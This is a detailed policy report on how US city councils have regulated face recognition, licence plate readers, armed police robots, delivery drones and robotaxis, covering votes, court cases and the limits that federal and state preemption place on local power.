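**Errors that differ by race.** San Francisco's ordinance states that the technology "will exacerbate racial injustice". The best-known evidence at the time was *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from their face. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, against at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. But guessing sex is a different task from identifying someone. The same year, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran a test closer to police use, comparing photographs of members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots using Amazon's software. The software wrongly matched 28 members,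 and people of colour were heavily over-represented among them. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence setting, which was lower than the one Amazon recommended to police.

Much better evidence came in December 2019, after San Francisco had voted. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for others. Many of the American-made algorithms falsely matched Black and Asian faces more often than white ones. The gap varied widely between algorithms, and some of the most accurate had little or none.

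Newer tests suggest that differences in errors between ethnic groups depend on the setting as well as the program. Britain's National Physical Laboratory examined the live system used by London's police in 2023 and found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the recommended setting, but more false alarms for Black people at lower settings. The laboratory's tests of the program that British police use to search custody photographs became public in December 2025. At a low setting, the program produced false matches for 0.04 per cent of white people, 4.0 per cent of Asian people and 5.5 per cent of Black people.

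The racial bias argument against face recognition is now weaker for the best systems at a strict setting, but it still matters because police can lower the setting to get more leads. A council that approves a good program has not necessarily approved the way officers will use it.

**Tracking the public.** The other objection is that face recognition would let the government follow anyone, anywhere, without their knowledge. The ACLU argued that it would "suppress civic engagement", in a statement quoted by the legal information site FindLaw. The groups that had campaigned for San Francisco's law called face surveillance "incompatible with a healthy democracy", according to the ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*. In 2019 such tracking was still largely a prediction for American cities, although half of all Americans were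 reportedly already in a face recognition database, according to FindLaw.

Better accuracy makes this objection stronger. Mehrotra (2019) reported that Brian Hofer, who chaired the Privacy Advisory Commission in neighbouring Oakland, worried that the technology would "get too good and be the perfect form of surveillance". Improved test results would give a council reason to reconsider a ban based on inaccuracy, but not one based on Hofer's worry. San Francisco's findings include both reasons, so improved accuracy would address only one of them.

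**Investigative value.** Supporters said that face recognition solved crimes. FindLaw cited New York, where police had used driving licence records and face recognition to arrest more than 4,000 people. That figure is limited evidence for the claim, because the state's licensing agency was mostly searching its own clear, front-facing photographs for people who held licences under more than one name. A robbery suspect on a shop's security camera is much harder to identify. The figure also doesn't show how many of those people investigators would have caught anyway.

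Accuracy tests can't show whether face recognition leads to convictions that police could not have got otherwise, because they only measure whether a program finds the right face. Some councils still found the argument for using it persuasive. New Orleans, for example, banned face recognition in 2020 but let its police use it again, with conditions, in 2022.

### The 2026 votes on licence plate readers

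An automated licence plate reader is a camera that records the number plate, make, model and colour of every passing car. It doesn't identify faces, and San Francisco's ordinance required approval for its use but did not ban it. Most of the 2026 disputes concerned one company, Flock Safety, whose customers can open their records to other police departments, so one city's cameras can become part of a national search system.

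San Diego's council voted 7–0 on 16 November 2026 to end its 2023 camera contract with Flock. About ten years earlier, the city had agreed to spend $30 million on streetlight cameras, partly to collect traffic data, but public opposition ended the project, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a newspaper history reposted by the San Diego advocacy group PANA.

San Diego's approval law, the Trust Ordinance, requires the council to review police surveillance tools every year. At the 2025 review, council members Stephen Whitburn, Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert voted to keep the plate readers. Whitburn changed sides in October 2026, and a council committee voted to end the contract. At that point, the full council still had to agree, and Mayor Todd Gloria could veto the decision (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*).

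Then the council learned that police had used the readers in an internal investigation to track an officer and a domestic violence victim. Investigators suspected the two of having an inappropriate relationship. Campillo and von Wilpert withdrew their support, which gave opponents enough votes to override a veto, and Gloria promised not to issue one, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). The department said it had used the readers in six misconduct investigations, each about a specific allegation, and that its policy allowed this. San Francisco's ordinance would not have prevented this tracking either, because it does not cover internal investigations of city employees.

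The council also voted 5–2 to withdraw approval for the current streetlight cameras, and it renewed dozens of other police surveillance tools the same night. The annual review let the council stop a programme it had approved a year before, with no need for a new law, which is roughly what the review's designers must have hoped for.

New Bedford had no such review, and its dispute took longer. Police bought Flock cameras in late 2024 and had installed 20 by June 2026. The city switched them off in August. *City Council passes temporary ordinance continuing Flock shutdown* (Lennon, 2026) reports that the council passed a temporary ordinance in September to keep them off, and that Councillor Shane Burgo wanted "tangible" regulation to follow, not a permanent ban. In October the city told Flock it would let the contract expire on 12 November, according to *New Bedford confirms it won’t renew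 Flock license-plate reader contract* (Bianchi, 2026).

Mayor Jon Mitchell nonetheless vetoed the council's measure and proposed rules instead, according to The New Bedford Light's *Mitchell puts forth his own license plate reader ordinance* (2026). On 25 November the council overrode the veto by 8 votes to 3, as Focal News' *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras* (2026) reported. Eight votes was the minimum, since an override takes two-thirds of the 11 members. Mitchell accused the council of throwing the baby out with the bathwater. The cameras were already off and the contract had lapsed, so the vote decided whether the city could easily bring them back.

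Providence, Rhode Island, went furthest when its council voted on 3 December to ban plate readers on city property and to stop the city from using them. Mayor Brett Smiley promised a veto and said the cameras had helped police find missing children and, within hours, a stabbing suspect. The ban passed 9–3, one vote short of the 10 needed to override a veto, according to News Radio 920 AM & 104.7 FM's *Mayor Promises Veto Of Council Ban Of Automated Reading Cameras* (2026).

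### From bias to data sharing

In 2019 people objected mainly to what a city's own police would do with face recognition, while objections to plate readers in 2026 were more often about who else could see the data. Providence residents had complained all year about reports that federal immigration authorities had searched Flock's records, according to Focal News' *Providence City Council Bans Flock Cameras* (2026). They also complained about mistaken identifications and about officers who shared passwords or looked people up for personal reasons. Councillor Sue AnderBois objected that a private company stored information on residents' movements.

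In the New Bedford debate, people cited a Texas sheriff's office that had tracked a woman after what the authorities described as a self-administered abortion. According to CAI (2026), a Massachusetts public radio station, an officer had written that the search was for her safety because of the amount of blood in her home. Both accounts may be true, but the worry for a Massachusetts council was that an officer in a state with different laws could search records from its streets.

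Cities had already tried to limit the sharing. New Bedford's police opted out of nationwide sharing in November 2025, but about 125 police departments still had access to the city's data. Once a record has reached another department, the council that paid for the camera has little say over it. San Francisco's 2019 procedure required each policy to name the agencies that could receive data and to explain how the department would make them comply. It is not clear, though, how a city would discover that one of those agencies had passed a record on. Councils that don't trust the department's explanation can avoid the problem by not collecting the records.

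San Diego fits this account less well, since the incident that decided the vote involved its own police. But Whitburn had changed position before the council heard of the incident, and *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026) described growing concern about both privacy and police abuse.

Atlanta chose oversight instead of a ban. In November, its council debated a three-tier system that would require public comment or a full council vote for the tools with the greatest impact (Llerena, 2026, *Atlanta City Council discusses new oversight for surveillance technology*). On 7 December, the council passed an ordinance that requires a public inventory of the city's surveillance tools (Toone, 2026, *Atlanta City Council passes surveillance oversight ordinance*). The ACLU of Georgia (2026) called the ordinance a missed opportunity.

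### Armed robots

San Francisco's police also needed the board's approval for their robots, because a 2021 California law requires local police to get permission from their governing body for military equipment. The department had about a dozen working robots in 2022, mainly for bomb disposal and inspecting dangerous places. Supervisor Aaron Peskin, who had written the face recognition ban, added a sentence to the draft policy forbidding police to use robots as force against any person. The police replaced it with language allowing robots to kill when an imminent risk to life outweighed any other option.

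The department wanted to be able to send in a robot carrying an explosive charge, as police in Dallas had done in 2016 to kill a gunman who had shot dead five officers. It did not plan to put guns on the robots. An officer would steer the robot and a senior commander would have to authorise the attack, so a person would make every decision.

On 29 November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a policy that let police use robots to kill. Supporters thought police should have the option in a mass shooting. Opponents feared that officers would use a weapon more readily from a safe distance, and would use it most in poor and minority neighbourhoods. Protests and national press coverage followed, which showed the supervisors how many people objected. An ordinance in San Francisco needs two votes, and at the second, on 6 December, the board reversed itself, barred the police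 from using robots to kill and sent the question back to a committee.

In Atlanta, council member Liliana Bakhtiari proposed barring the city's police from acquiring AI tools that can use lethal force without human oversight (Abusaid, *‘Robots with guns’*, 2026). The measure is called the H.A.L.T. Act, short for Human Authority over Lethal Technology. Bakhtiari argued that AI was already widespread and that "it doesn't take a lot to weaponize what is already there" (WSB-TV, *As AI in policing grows more powerful*, 2026). The council acted on 19 October 2026, and Ritchie described the result as a prohibition on armed robots (*Atlanta City Council halts ‘robots with guns,’ endorses Starbucks boycott*, 2026).

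Bakhtiari's proposal was narrower than that description. A rule against lethal force without human oversight would stop a machine from choosing its own target, but it would allow the kind of robot Dallas used, because an officer controlled it. A New York City bill that council member Jennifer Gutiérrez introduced on 30 April 2026 would forbid both. It would bar police from using or threatening to use any armed robot, and from using any robot in a way substantially likely to injure someone, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 871* (2026). The bill went to the council's public safety committee.

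## Delivery drones: federal airspace and local land

A US city council can usually decide where a delivery drone takes off, but it has almost no say over how the drone flies, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates flight. Cities keep their ordinary powers over land, noise, nuisance and privacy, as long as they don't use them to regulate flight.

Cities care about where delivery drones take off because one site can serve a whole city and several of its neighbours. Amazon's MK30 drone, which is about five and a half feet across, carries packages of up to five pounds to customers within 7.5 miles of a warehouse, an area of about 177 square miles. According to *For Drone Deliveries in Flight* (Kaye, 2026), Amazon had 16 active sites in the United States in October 2026 and planned to reach 500 cities and towns by the end of the year. Walmart announced in November that it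 would expand its service with the drone company Zipline to 300 sites.

### What the FAA leaves to cities

The main guide for councils is the FAA's *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (2023), a fact sheet that replaced one from 2015. The FAA claims exclusive authority in it over aviation safety and the efficient use of airspace. A city may not regulate either subject at any height, even by copying a federal rule and enforcing it locally.

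Whether federal law displaces a local rule therefore depends partly on the rule's purpose. If a city sets flight paths to protect people from falling drones, federal law displaces the rule even if it barely inconveniences the operator. If the rule has another aim, such as privacy, the main question is how much it restricts drone flights. The FAA thinks a privacy ban on flights over an entire city would very likely fail, but a restriction on low flights over parks or schools is more likely to stand. It has little objection to local laws on zoning, voyeurism or trespass, many of which already apply to people without drones.

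Delivery companies have a further defence against local rules. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 expressly preempts state and local laws related to the prices, routes or services of an air carrier with federal authority to provide interstate transport. According to the FAA, this includes laws that don't mention prices, routes or services but significantly affect them. A city's drone rule could therefore apply to hobbyists but not to Amazon.

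These distinctions also affect the reasons councils give in public for restricting drones. Kaye reported that an Amazon drone got caught in utility lines and crashed into a garage in Huntington Woods, Michigan, on 20 November 2026, and that the FAA is investigating. A council that cited the crash as its reason for restricting flights would give the company its best argument in court. Councils have a legal incentive to cite noise and land use even if their members worry more about accidents, so the reasons given in a drone ordinance are a poor guide to which risks concern those members most.

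The fact sheet is the agency's reading of the law, and a court could disagree. Judges once deferred readily to an agency's interpretation of its own rules, but the Supreme Court narrowed that practice in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019).

### Singer v. City of Newton

Newton, a city near Boston, passed a drone ordinance in December 2016, mainly to protect residents' privacy. Offenders received a warning, then a $50 fine. Michael Singer, a resident with an FAA drone pilot's certificate, challenged four of its provisions. In September 2017, the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts struck down all four in *Singer v. City of Newton*.

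One of Newton's rules required owners to register every drone with the city clerk. The FAA had declared that federal registration was the only kind allowed unless the agency approved another, and Newton had not asked for approval. The city argued that its rule filled a gap, because an appeals court had ruled earlier that year that the FAA could not make hobbyists register. Judge William Young rejected this argument because the rule covered all drones, including commercial ones, at any altitude.

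Newton also barred flights below 400 feet over private property without the owner's permission, and flights at any height over city property without the city's. Federal rules generally keep small drones below 400 feet, so a pilot without permission could not legally fly anywhere in Newton. Young called the result "an essential ban on drone use" and held that it obstructed Congress's 2012 instruction to bring drones into the national airspace.

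The remaining provision prohibited flying a drone beyond the operator's sight. The FAA had a similar rule, but it allowed a designated observer to watch the drone instead, and it could waive the requirement. Newton's rule had neither exception. Young held that it interfered with federal regulation of air safety. This part of the ruling matters most to delivery companies, whose business depends on flying drones out of the operator's sight. If Newton had won, other cities could have used similar bans to stop deliveries.

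Young rejected Singer's argument that federal law left no room for local drone rules, citing FAA statements that land use, zoning, privacy and trespass were generally local matters. The provisions Singer hadn't challenged remained in force, including bans on using drones for surveillance and on interfering with crewed aircraft. Young added that Newton was free to redraft the rest.

The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, cautioned against reading the case too broadly. Young did not decide how close to the ground federal airspace extends, and the decision does not support a claim that federal law displaces every local rule affecting airspace. Other courts need not follow the ruling, because it came from one trial judge. The case also did not test the Airline Deregulation Act, because Singer was not running a delivery service.

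The FAA has since tried to narrow the room that Young left for local regulation. In its 2015 fact sheet, the agency recommended that cities consult it before restricting flights, and Young relied on similar language when he concluded that some local regulation was possible. In the 2023 version, the FAA denies that this wording ever implied shared control and rules out "co-regulation" of drone safety or airspace with the states. It still accepts local rules on other subjects and cites Young's decision in support of its view of citywide bans. The remaining disagreement is mostly about rules that have a local purpose but affect where drones fly.

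### The unfinished rule on flights out of sight

Most commercial drones still cannot fly beyond the operator's sight without an individual FAA waiver, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The proposed Part 108 regulations would create a standard way to get permission for routine flights of this kind.

The rule is late. In 2024, Congress gave the FAA four months, until September, to publish a proposal, but the agency took until 7 August 2025. An executive order President Trump signed in June 2025 set a deadline of 1 February 2026 for the final version, and the FAA missed that too, according to DroneXL (2026), a trade news site. Congress's deadline for the final version was 7 December 2026. Four days before that, the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, which had held it since 10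 July, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

Much of the argument is about which aircraft must give way. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to yield to a drone in some circumstances, though not near airports or over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning to prevent collisions between crewed aircraft and drones.

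A city can't control right of way in the air, but the final rule will affect how many companies ask the city for land. Laura Kilgarriff, an aviation lawyer, told Kaye that the rule would greatly expand flights beyond the operator's sight, and that more cities might then pass ordinances to see what they could control through land use. The limits of those powers would also be tested more often.

### Land-use decisions over launch sites

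Whether a city uses its land powers before or after the first delivery makes a large difference. The council of College Station, Texas, approved zoning for an Amazon drone site in 2022, before deliveries began that December. Neighbours complained about the noise, especially from take-offs and landings. When Amazon asked the FAA in 2024 for permission to go from 200 flights a day to 469, Mayor John Nichols wrote to the agency to object.

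By then the city could only comment on somebody else's decision. It had already agreed to the site, and Texas law bars cities from most regulation of drone operations. Amazon told residents that it planned to leave when its lease ran out in 2025. The neighbours wanted this, but it was the company's choice, and the city could not have forced the company out by limiting the number of flights.

Amazon wanted to add drone take-off and landing areas to its existing warehouse in Westborough, Massachusetts. In October 2026, before any drone had taken off, residents overwhelmingly approved a bylaw to restrict the service, according to CBS News' *Massachusetts town approves new bylaw to restrict Amazon drone deliveries* (2026). On 30 October Amazon asked the planning board to let it withdraw its application "without prejudice", which means it could apply again.

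Gehr (2026) reported for the Massachusetts Municipal Association, in *After backlash, Amazon withdraws plans for drone deliveries*, that the flights from Westborough would have reached 15 neighbouring municipalities. The association had lobbied against the plan, so its account of why Amazon withdrew is not neutral. Its complaint about the process is fair, though, because only Westborough, the town with the warehouse, had an application before its planning board.

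Zoning can also work in a company's favour. On 19 November the planning commission in Jacksonville, Florida, approved two zoning applications for an Amazon launch site at a warehouse, according to Focal News' *Jacksonville Planning Commission Clears Path for Amazon Drone Deliveries* (2026). Amazon still needed FAA approval and further local sign-off. North Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, by contrast, moved to restrict the service, while officials in some other places have deferred to the FAA.

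### Portland's moratorium

Amazon planned to start drone deliveries in Portland, Oregon, in 2027 from a warehouse in the north of the city. Neighbours objected to the noise, the loss of privacy and the effect on wildlife. The city code did not mention delivery drones, so Councilors Sameer Kanal and Elana Pirtle-Guiney asked the council to begin the process of pausing new drone facilities until it had written rules.

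On 14 October 2026 the council voted 11 to 0, with Councilor Loretta Smith absent, to let itself consider a moratorium on delivery drones. OPB's *Portland considers moratorium on delivery drones* (2026) reported that Kanal told members they were deciding only whether the council should be "allowed to consider one". State law required the city to wait at least 45 days before voting on the moratorium itself.

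Local accounts differ on who decides on the moratorium. *City council votes on drone moratorium request* (Quinn, 2026) described the resolution as a request to Oregon's land-use department. OPB described a council vote after the waiting period, and Kaye reported in December that the council would vote soon. Most likely, the resolution started the notice period that the state department requires, and the council then makes the decision.

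Jessica Marquez of the Kenton Neighborhood Association told the council that it "can't easily undo" an approval and that later applicants would cite Amazon's as a precedent. College Station's experience supports her first point.

Amazon had cancelled its first meeting with the permitting department the day before the council voted. Kaye attributes the cancellation to the council's decision to put the moratorium on its agenda. The timing fits, but Kirchmeier (2026) reports in *What's Amazon's next move on drone deliveries?* that Amazon gave no reason and declined to say whether it would reapply. Kirchmeier searched informally for other projects Amazon had cancelled because of local government opposition and found none. The article is dated 30 October, the day Amazon asked to withdraw in Westborough.

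The neighbourhood groups are also looking at whether the drones would break the city's noise standards, and U.S. Representative Maxine Dexter of Oregon has offered to raise their concerns with the FAA. The likely noise is hard to judge because it is unclear where the estimate of daily flights comes from. Kirchmeier wrote that the FAA had approved up to 1,000 flights a day from the warehouse, but two weeks earlier, in the same newspaper, Quinn had given that figure as one reported by other communities.

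### A depot beside a neighbourhood

Suppose a federally authorized air carrier wants to build a drone depot on a commercial site next to houses. State law lets the city regulate land and noise, and the city council asks its attorney about five rules. Courts have not ruled on most of them, so the answers below are forecasts based on the FAA's guidance, *Singer* and the Supreme Court's *Burbank* decision on night-time jet take-offs.

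| Possible rule | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Drones must stay at least 200 feet above the neighbourhood | Would not survive |
| The company must register each drone with the city clerk | Unsettled |
| No depot within 500 feet of a home | Would probably survive |
| No take-offs between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m. | Unsettled |
| No more than 60 decibels at the edge of the depot's land | Unsettled for drones, but probably valid for equipment on the ground |

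The minimum altitude is the weakest of the five. If the council adopts it for safety, the FAA's authority over safety displaces it. Calling it a privacy rule helps only a little. Federal rules generally keep small drones below 400 feet, so a 200-foot floor would take away half of their usable height. It would also stop them from descending to deliver to the houses below, which the company would argue directly affects its services. A low-altitude restriction over a single school playground would be much more likely to survive a challenge, because drones could go around it.

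Young rejected local registration in *Singer*, relying on the FAA's 2015 position that cities could not require it without the agency's approval. The FAA now lists "ministerial" registration, which only records who owns what, among the local rules that would probably stand. The city could therefore ask for the company's name and the drones' serial numbers. But it would be regulating aviation safety if it refused to register a drone until the company had proved that the machine was safe or its operators had taken a course. Even a simple form might fail against an air carrier if the fee were high enough to affect prices. Registration would also be of little use to the council, which already knows who owns the depot.

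Zoning is the council's best option. The FAA accepts that states have a valid interest in choosing where aircraft operate on the ground, and says that rules on take-off and landing sites have no direct effect on where drones may fly. A 500-foot distance from homes resembles the separation that cities require for many noisy businesses. The legal risk grows as the rule covers more land. If it left no lawful site anywhere in a large city, the company could argue that the council had in effect banned its service, as Newton's two permission rules did together. That argument would be weaker against a small town, because a depot just over the boundary could still reach its residents, but this also means the town's zoning would do less to keep drones away.

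Limits on operating hours are harder to predict because they concern both the land and the flights. A city can ordinarily limit the hours at which a business loads vans or leaves its floodlights on, but a ban on take-offs at night is close to what Burbank tried. The council could argue that Burbank was regulating an airport and that it is only regulating a warehouse, but the effect on aircraft would be much the same. The FAA's guidance covers the location of take-off sites and doesn't mention their hours. The council would be safer limiting activity on the ground, or negotiating the hours as a condition of the land-use permit, which a company in a hurry might accept even if it could have fought it. If the city owned the site, it could try to put the hours in the lease, since the Supreme Court expressly left open in *Burbank* what a city may do as an airport's owner.

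The FAA regulates aircraft noise at its source, so a city can't require quieter rotors or ban a drone model for being too loud. A property-line noise limit on every business in the zone would probably be valid for the depot's generators and forklifts, but nobody knows whether it could also count the drones as they rise over the fence. If it could, the company might have to move its launch pads further from the houses, which looks like land-use regulation, or reduce its flights, which looks like aviation regulation. The council would also need its own measurements, because the same drone could meet the limit at one point on the boundary and exceed it at another. Portland's local paper reports about 68 decibels for the MK30 but doesn't give a distance.

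## Robotaxis: cities with the problem but little of the power

Cities maintain and police the streets that robotaxis use, but they rarely decide whether robotaxis may operate. Pickar (2026) reported in *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* that, at the end of July 2026, none of the 12 American cities with robotaxis could regulate them. Only the states had given permission for them to operate. More than 16 states have passed laws on driverless cars that preempt city rules, much as Florida's statute does for delivery robots.

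### California's two licences

A company that wants to sell driverless rides in California needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive on public roads. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment (ordinary public use). The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates private passenger carriers, decides whether the company may carry the public and charge fares.

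Cities can file protests with both agencies, but neither agency has to act on them. A city ordinance requiring a licence for robotaxis would conflict with state law. California's Vehicle Code forbids local rules on matters it covers unless the legislature has expressly allowed them, and article XII of the state constitution bars cities from regulating anything the legislature has assigned to the commission. Glendale could limit sidewalk robots because no general state law settled who could run them.

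Cities do keep their powers over land. In 2023 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, asked San Francisco's Board of Supervisors to allow a 44-space car park on a plot it already owned. A retired member of the Teamsters, a union that represents many delivery drivers, objected that the company might later use the plot for automated deliveries. Waymo said that only its employees would park there. The supervisors refused unanimously, according to Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis*, a commentary that favours the technology. The refusal did not affect Waymo's taxis. Culver City, which could not regulate the cars themselves, similarly tried to use its land powers to pause depots for driverless fleets, but failed.

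### San Francisco's objections

In 2023 Waymo and Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, asked the commission to let them charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials objected, mainly because the cars got in the way of emergency crews. By August the fire department had recorded 55 such incidents that year, though without a similar count for human drivers, the number doesn't show whether robotaxis were worse. The commission approved both applications on 10 August by 3 votes to 1.

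The state could still withdraw the permits it had granted. In October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. In December the city attorney, David Chiu, sued the commission over its approval of Waymo, but Waymo kept expanding.

Daniel Lurie, who became mayor in 2025, was friendlier and welcomed Waymo onto Market Street, which is closed to private cars. During a large power cut that December, many Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark. Waymo said its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and that these requests had piled up. Such a fault is hard to find with a few cars on a normal day because it appears only when a whole fleet needs help at once.

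Robotaxis also stalled or ran out of battery and needed towing, most notoriously in the traffic jams of 4 July 2026, as Pho (2026) described in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*. There does not seem to be an official count of the 2026 incidents to compare with the fire department's 55. A state law that took effect in July 2026 gives police a way to create one. An officer can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company must report the notice to the DMV, which still decides what to do about it.

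On 28 July Mayor Lurie appeared with Kevin Mullin, who represents an area south of San Francisco in Congress, to support Mullin's proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, driving through active crime scenes and backing up junctions. San Francisco has its own police and traffic engineers, but Lurie had to ask Congress for these rules. The city's transit and public safety officials also backed the bill, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026).

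### San Diego's resolution and the freeway ban

San Diego objected before the service arrived. Times of San Diego (2025) reported that Waymo announced its plans there in November 2025, and that within about two weeks the regional transit system's taxi advisory committee had voted to oppose them. In January 2026 the transit system's full board agreed by 12 votes to 1. It asked the governor and legislature to restore communities' right to vote on driverless cars, in wording quoted by Times of San Diego (2026). The board also decided to protest to both state agencies and to support a ban at the city's airport, according to KPBS (2026). The airport ban was the most practical of these proposals, because an airport authority can set conditions for vehicles that pick up passengers on its land.

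None of this delayed the launch for long, if at all. Waymo received its final approval in August (Aere, 2026, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*) and began public rides on 1 September. On 14 September the city council unanimously passed a resolution urging the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars may operate (Voice of San Diego, 2026, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*). The resolution was a formal request and did not regulate anything, although some headlines described it as a resolution to regulate Waymo. That may explain why it passed so easily, since members who disagreed about the rules could still agree that the city should write them.

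A 2024 bill, SB 915, would have let cities regulate robotaxis, but it failed in the legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom, whose administration has consistently supported the technology, vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human driver in heavy driverless trucks. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the cities will be making their case to his successor.

On 11 November the state itself, through the California DMV, added a ban on freeway driving to Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The ban applied only to Waymo, which continued normal service on surface streets and could still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

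The DMV said the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering active construction zones, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On 5 November three of them drove into a closed work area on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and similar incidents had occurred on 18 May. On 6 November a Waymo in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280, and video of it spread widely. The company replied that the construction zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. The DMV acted on the risk to workers on foot, who had been in the areas the cars entered, rather than waiting for an injury.

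The restriction lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault. This was the second halt to the company's freeway rides in California in 2026, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo suspended freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

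A week after the order, San Diego's transport officials renewed their call for local control, citing the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station, as Murga (2026) reported in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*. A video also showed a Waymo stuck on the trolley tracks. The ban can support either side, because it shows that the cars had a serious fault and that the state was willing to act on it. San Diego's better argument is that the DMV dealt with state freeways, while a blocked trolley is a local problem that a state agency may not treat as urgent.

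Philadelphia is in much the same position. On 12 May 2026 council members joined religious leaders, unions and rideshare drivers in demanding that the Pennsylvania Department of Transportation halt Waymo in the city, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Activists and City Council want Waymo stopped in Philadelphia* (2026). Council members complained that the cars could operate beyond the city's control, WHYY reported in *Philadelphia officials question city’s lack of power over driverless cars* (2026).

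### Boston, Portland and Washington

Where state law has not settled the matter, a council can try to act before the companies launch. The result depends a good deal on what the law allows if the council does nothing.

| Place | Who decides | Position if the council does nothing | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and San Diego | State agencies | Robotaxis keep running | Appeals to Congress and the state |
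| Boston | Unsettled, with state bills pending in 2025 | No clear rule | Proposed ordinance requiring a human on board |
| Portland, Oregon | City, unless the state overrides it | 2018 permit rules continue | Committee revising the rules in July 2026 |
| Washington, D.C. | Council, subject to review by Congress | A human operator is compulsory | Committee killed the legalising bill on 12 November 2026 |

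Councilors Henry Santana and Erin Murphy introduced Boston's proposal, which went to committee on 6 August 2025, according to City of Boston's *City Council Committee On Government Operations Hearing On Docket #1432*. It would keep driverless cars out until the city had studied their effect on rideshare drivers' jobs and set up permits. After that, each car would still need a human safety operator able to intervene, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025). Like San Francisco's attendant rule for delivery robots, the operator requirement would remove the saving on wages and so amount to a ban on the business. In July 2026, Pickar still listed Boston among the cities trying to pass a law.

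Portland already had permit rules from 2018, and in late July its public works committee discussed how to update them. Members considered limits on fleet size and loading locations, data-sharing and privacy requirements, and several kinds of fee. Councilor Sameer Kanal, who also sponsored the resolution on delivery drones, wanted a ban and said it would take six words of code: "all vehicles require a human driver".

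The committee was more worried about the state. A bill to open Oregon to driverless cars, HB 4085, had failed in the last legislative session, and members expected another in 2027. They widely agreed that the city should put its rules into its code first. That would not protect the rules from a state law that expressly preempted them, but Portland could then argue its case in the state capital with a working permit system and a record of incidents, which may be the most it can hope for.

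Washington, D.C., has the most power of the three, because it has no state government above it. Its law requires a human operator behind the wheel, according to Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks* (2026), so companies need the council to pass a new law. Councilmember Charles Allen introduced a bill in May 2026 that would have allowed robotaxis. More than 80 people and organisations testified at a ten-hour hearing in July.

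Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, described the version that Allen published two days before the vote. It would have:

- capped fleets at 200 cars per operator and 800 in the whole city, with new legislation needed to raise the limit;
- given rideshare drivers, and contractors who maintain the cars, the right to organise and bargain collectively;
- required operators to begin adding wheelchair-accessible cars by 2032 at the latest, reaching 20 per cent of each fleet by 2034;
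- let the transport department stop an operator immediately if its cars threatened public safety;
- presumed that the software was in control if it had been active within 30 seconds before a crash.

The revision also made entry much cheaper. The first version charged $1 million to apply and $5 million for a permit. The second charged $15,000 to apply and $750 a car, or $165,000 in total for a full fleet of 200. An application would have counted as approved if the department missed its deadline, so officials could not have kept a company out by delaying.

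Rogers, who writes for the Innovation Majority Institute, called the bill the most comprehensive framework yet at city or state level. The transport committee killed it on 12 November (Bash 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). A bill with this many parts can lose votes both from members who think it too strict and from members who think it too lax, so the defeat is weak evidence that the committee feared the cars. The defeat left the human operator rule in place.

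### Safety arguments and labour arguments

Opponents of robotaxis usually make a safety case and a labour case together, and the evidence for one does little for the other.

Waymo responds to safety concerns by citing its crash record. In late 2025, KGTV reported, the company said its cars had driven 96 million miles without a human driver. By its own figures, they had 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have over the same distance, and 80 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. Several traffic safety experts consulted by Understanding AI thought Waymo's research credible. Understanding AI also examined earlier data covering 70 million miles and found that human drivers of other vehicles had clearly caused most of the crashes.

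The figures are good evidence about ordinary collisions but much weaker evidence about deaths. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a record of that length can't distinguish a safe system from an average one. The figures provide little evidence about highway work zones, because Waymo opened its freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. They also don't count cars that stop in front of ambulances without crashing, so San Francisco's main complaint could be entirely justified without affecting the injury figures.

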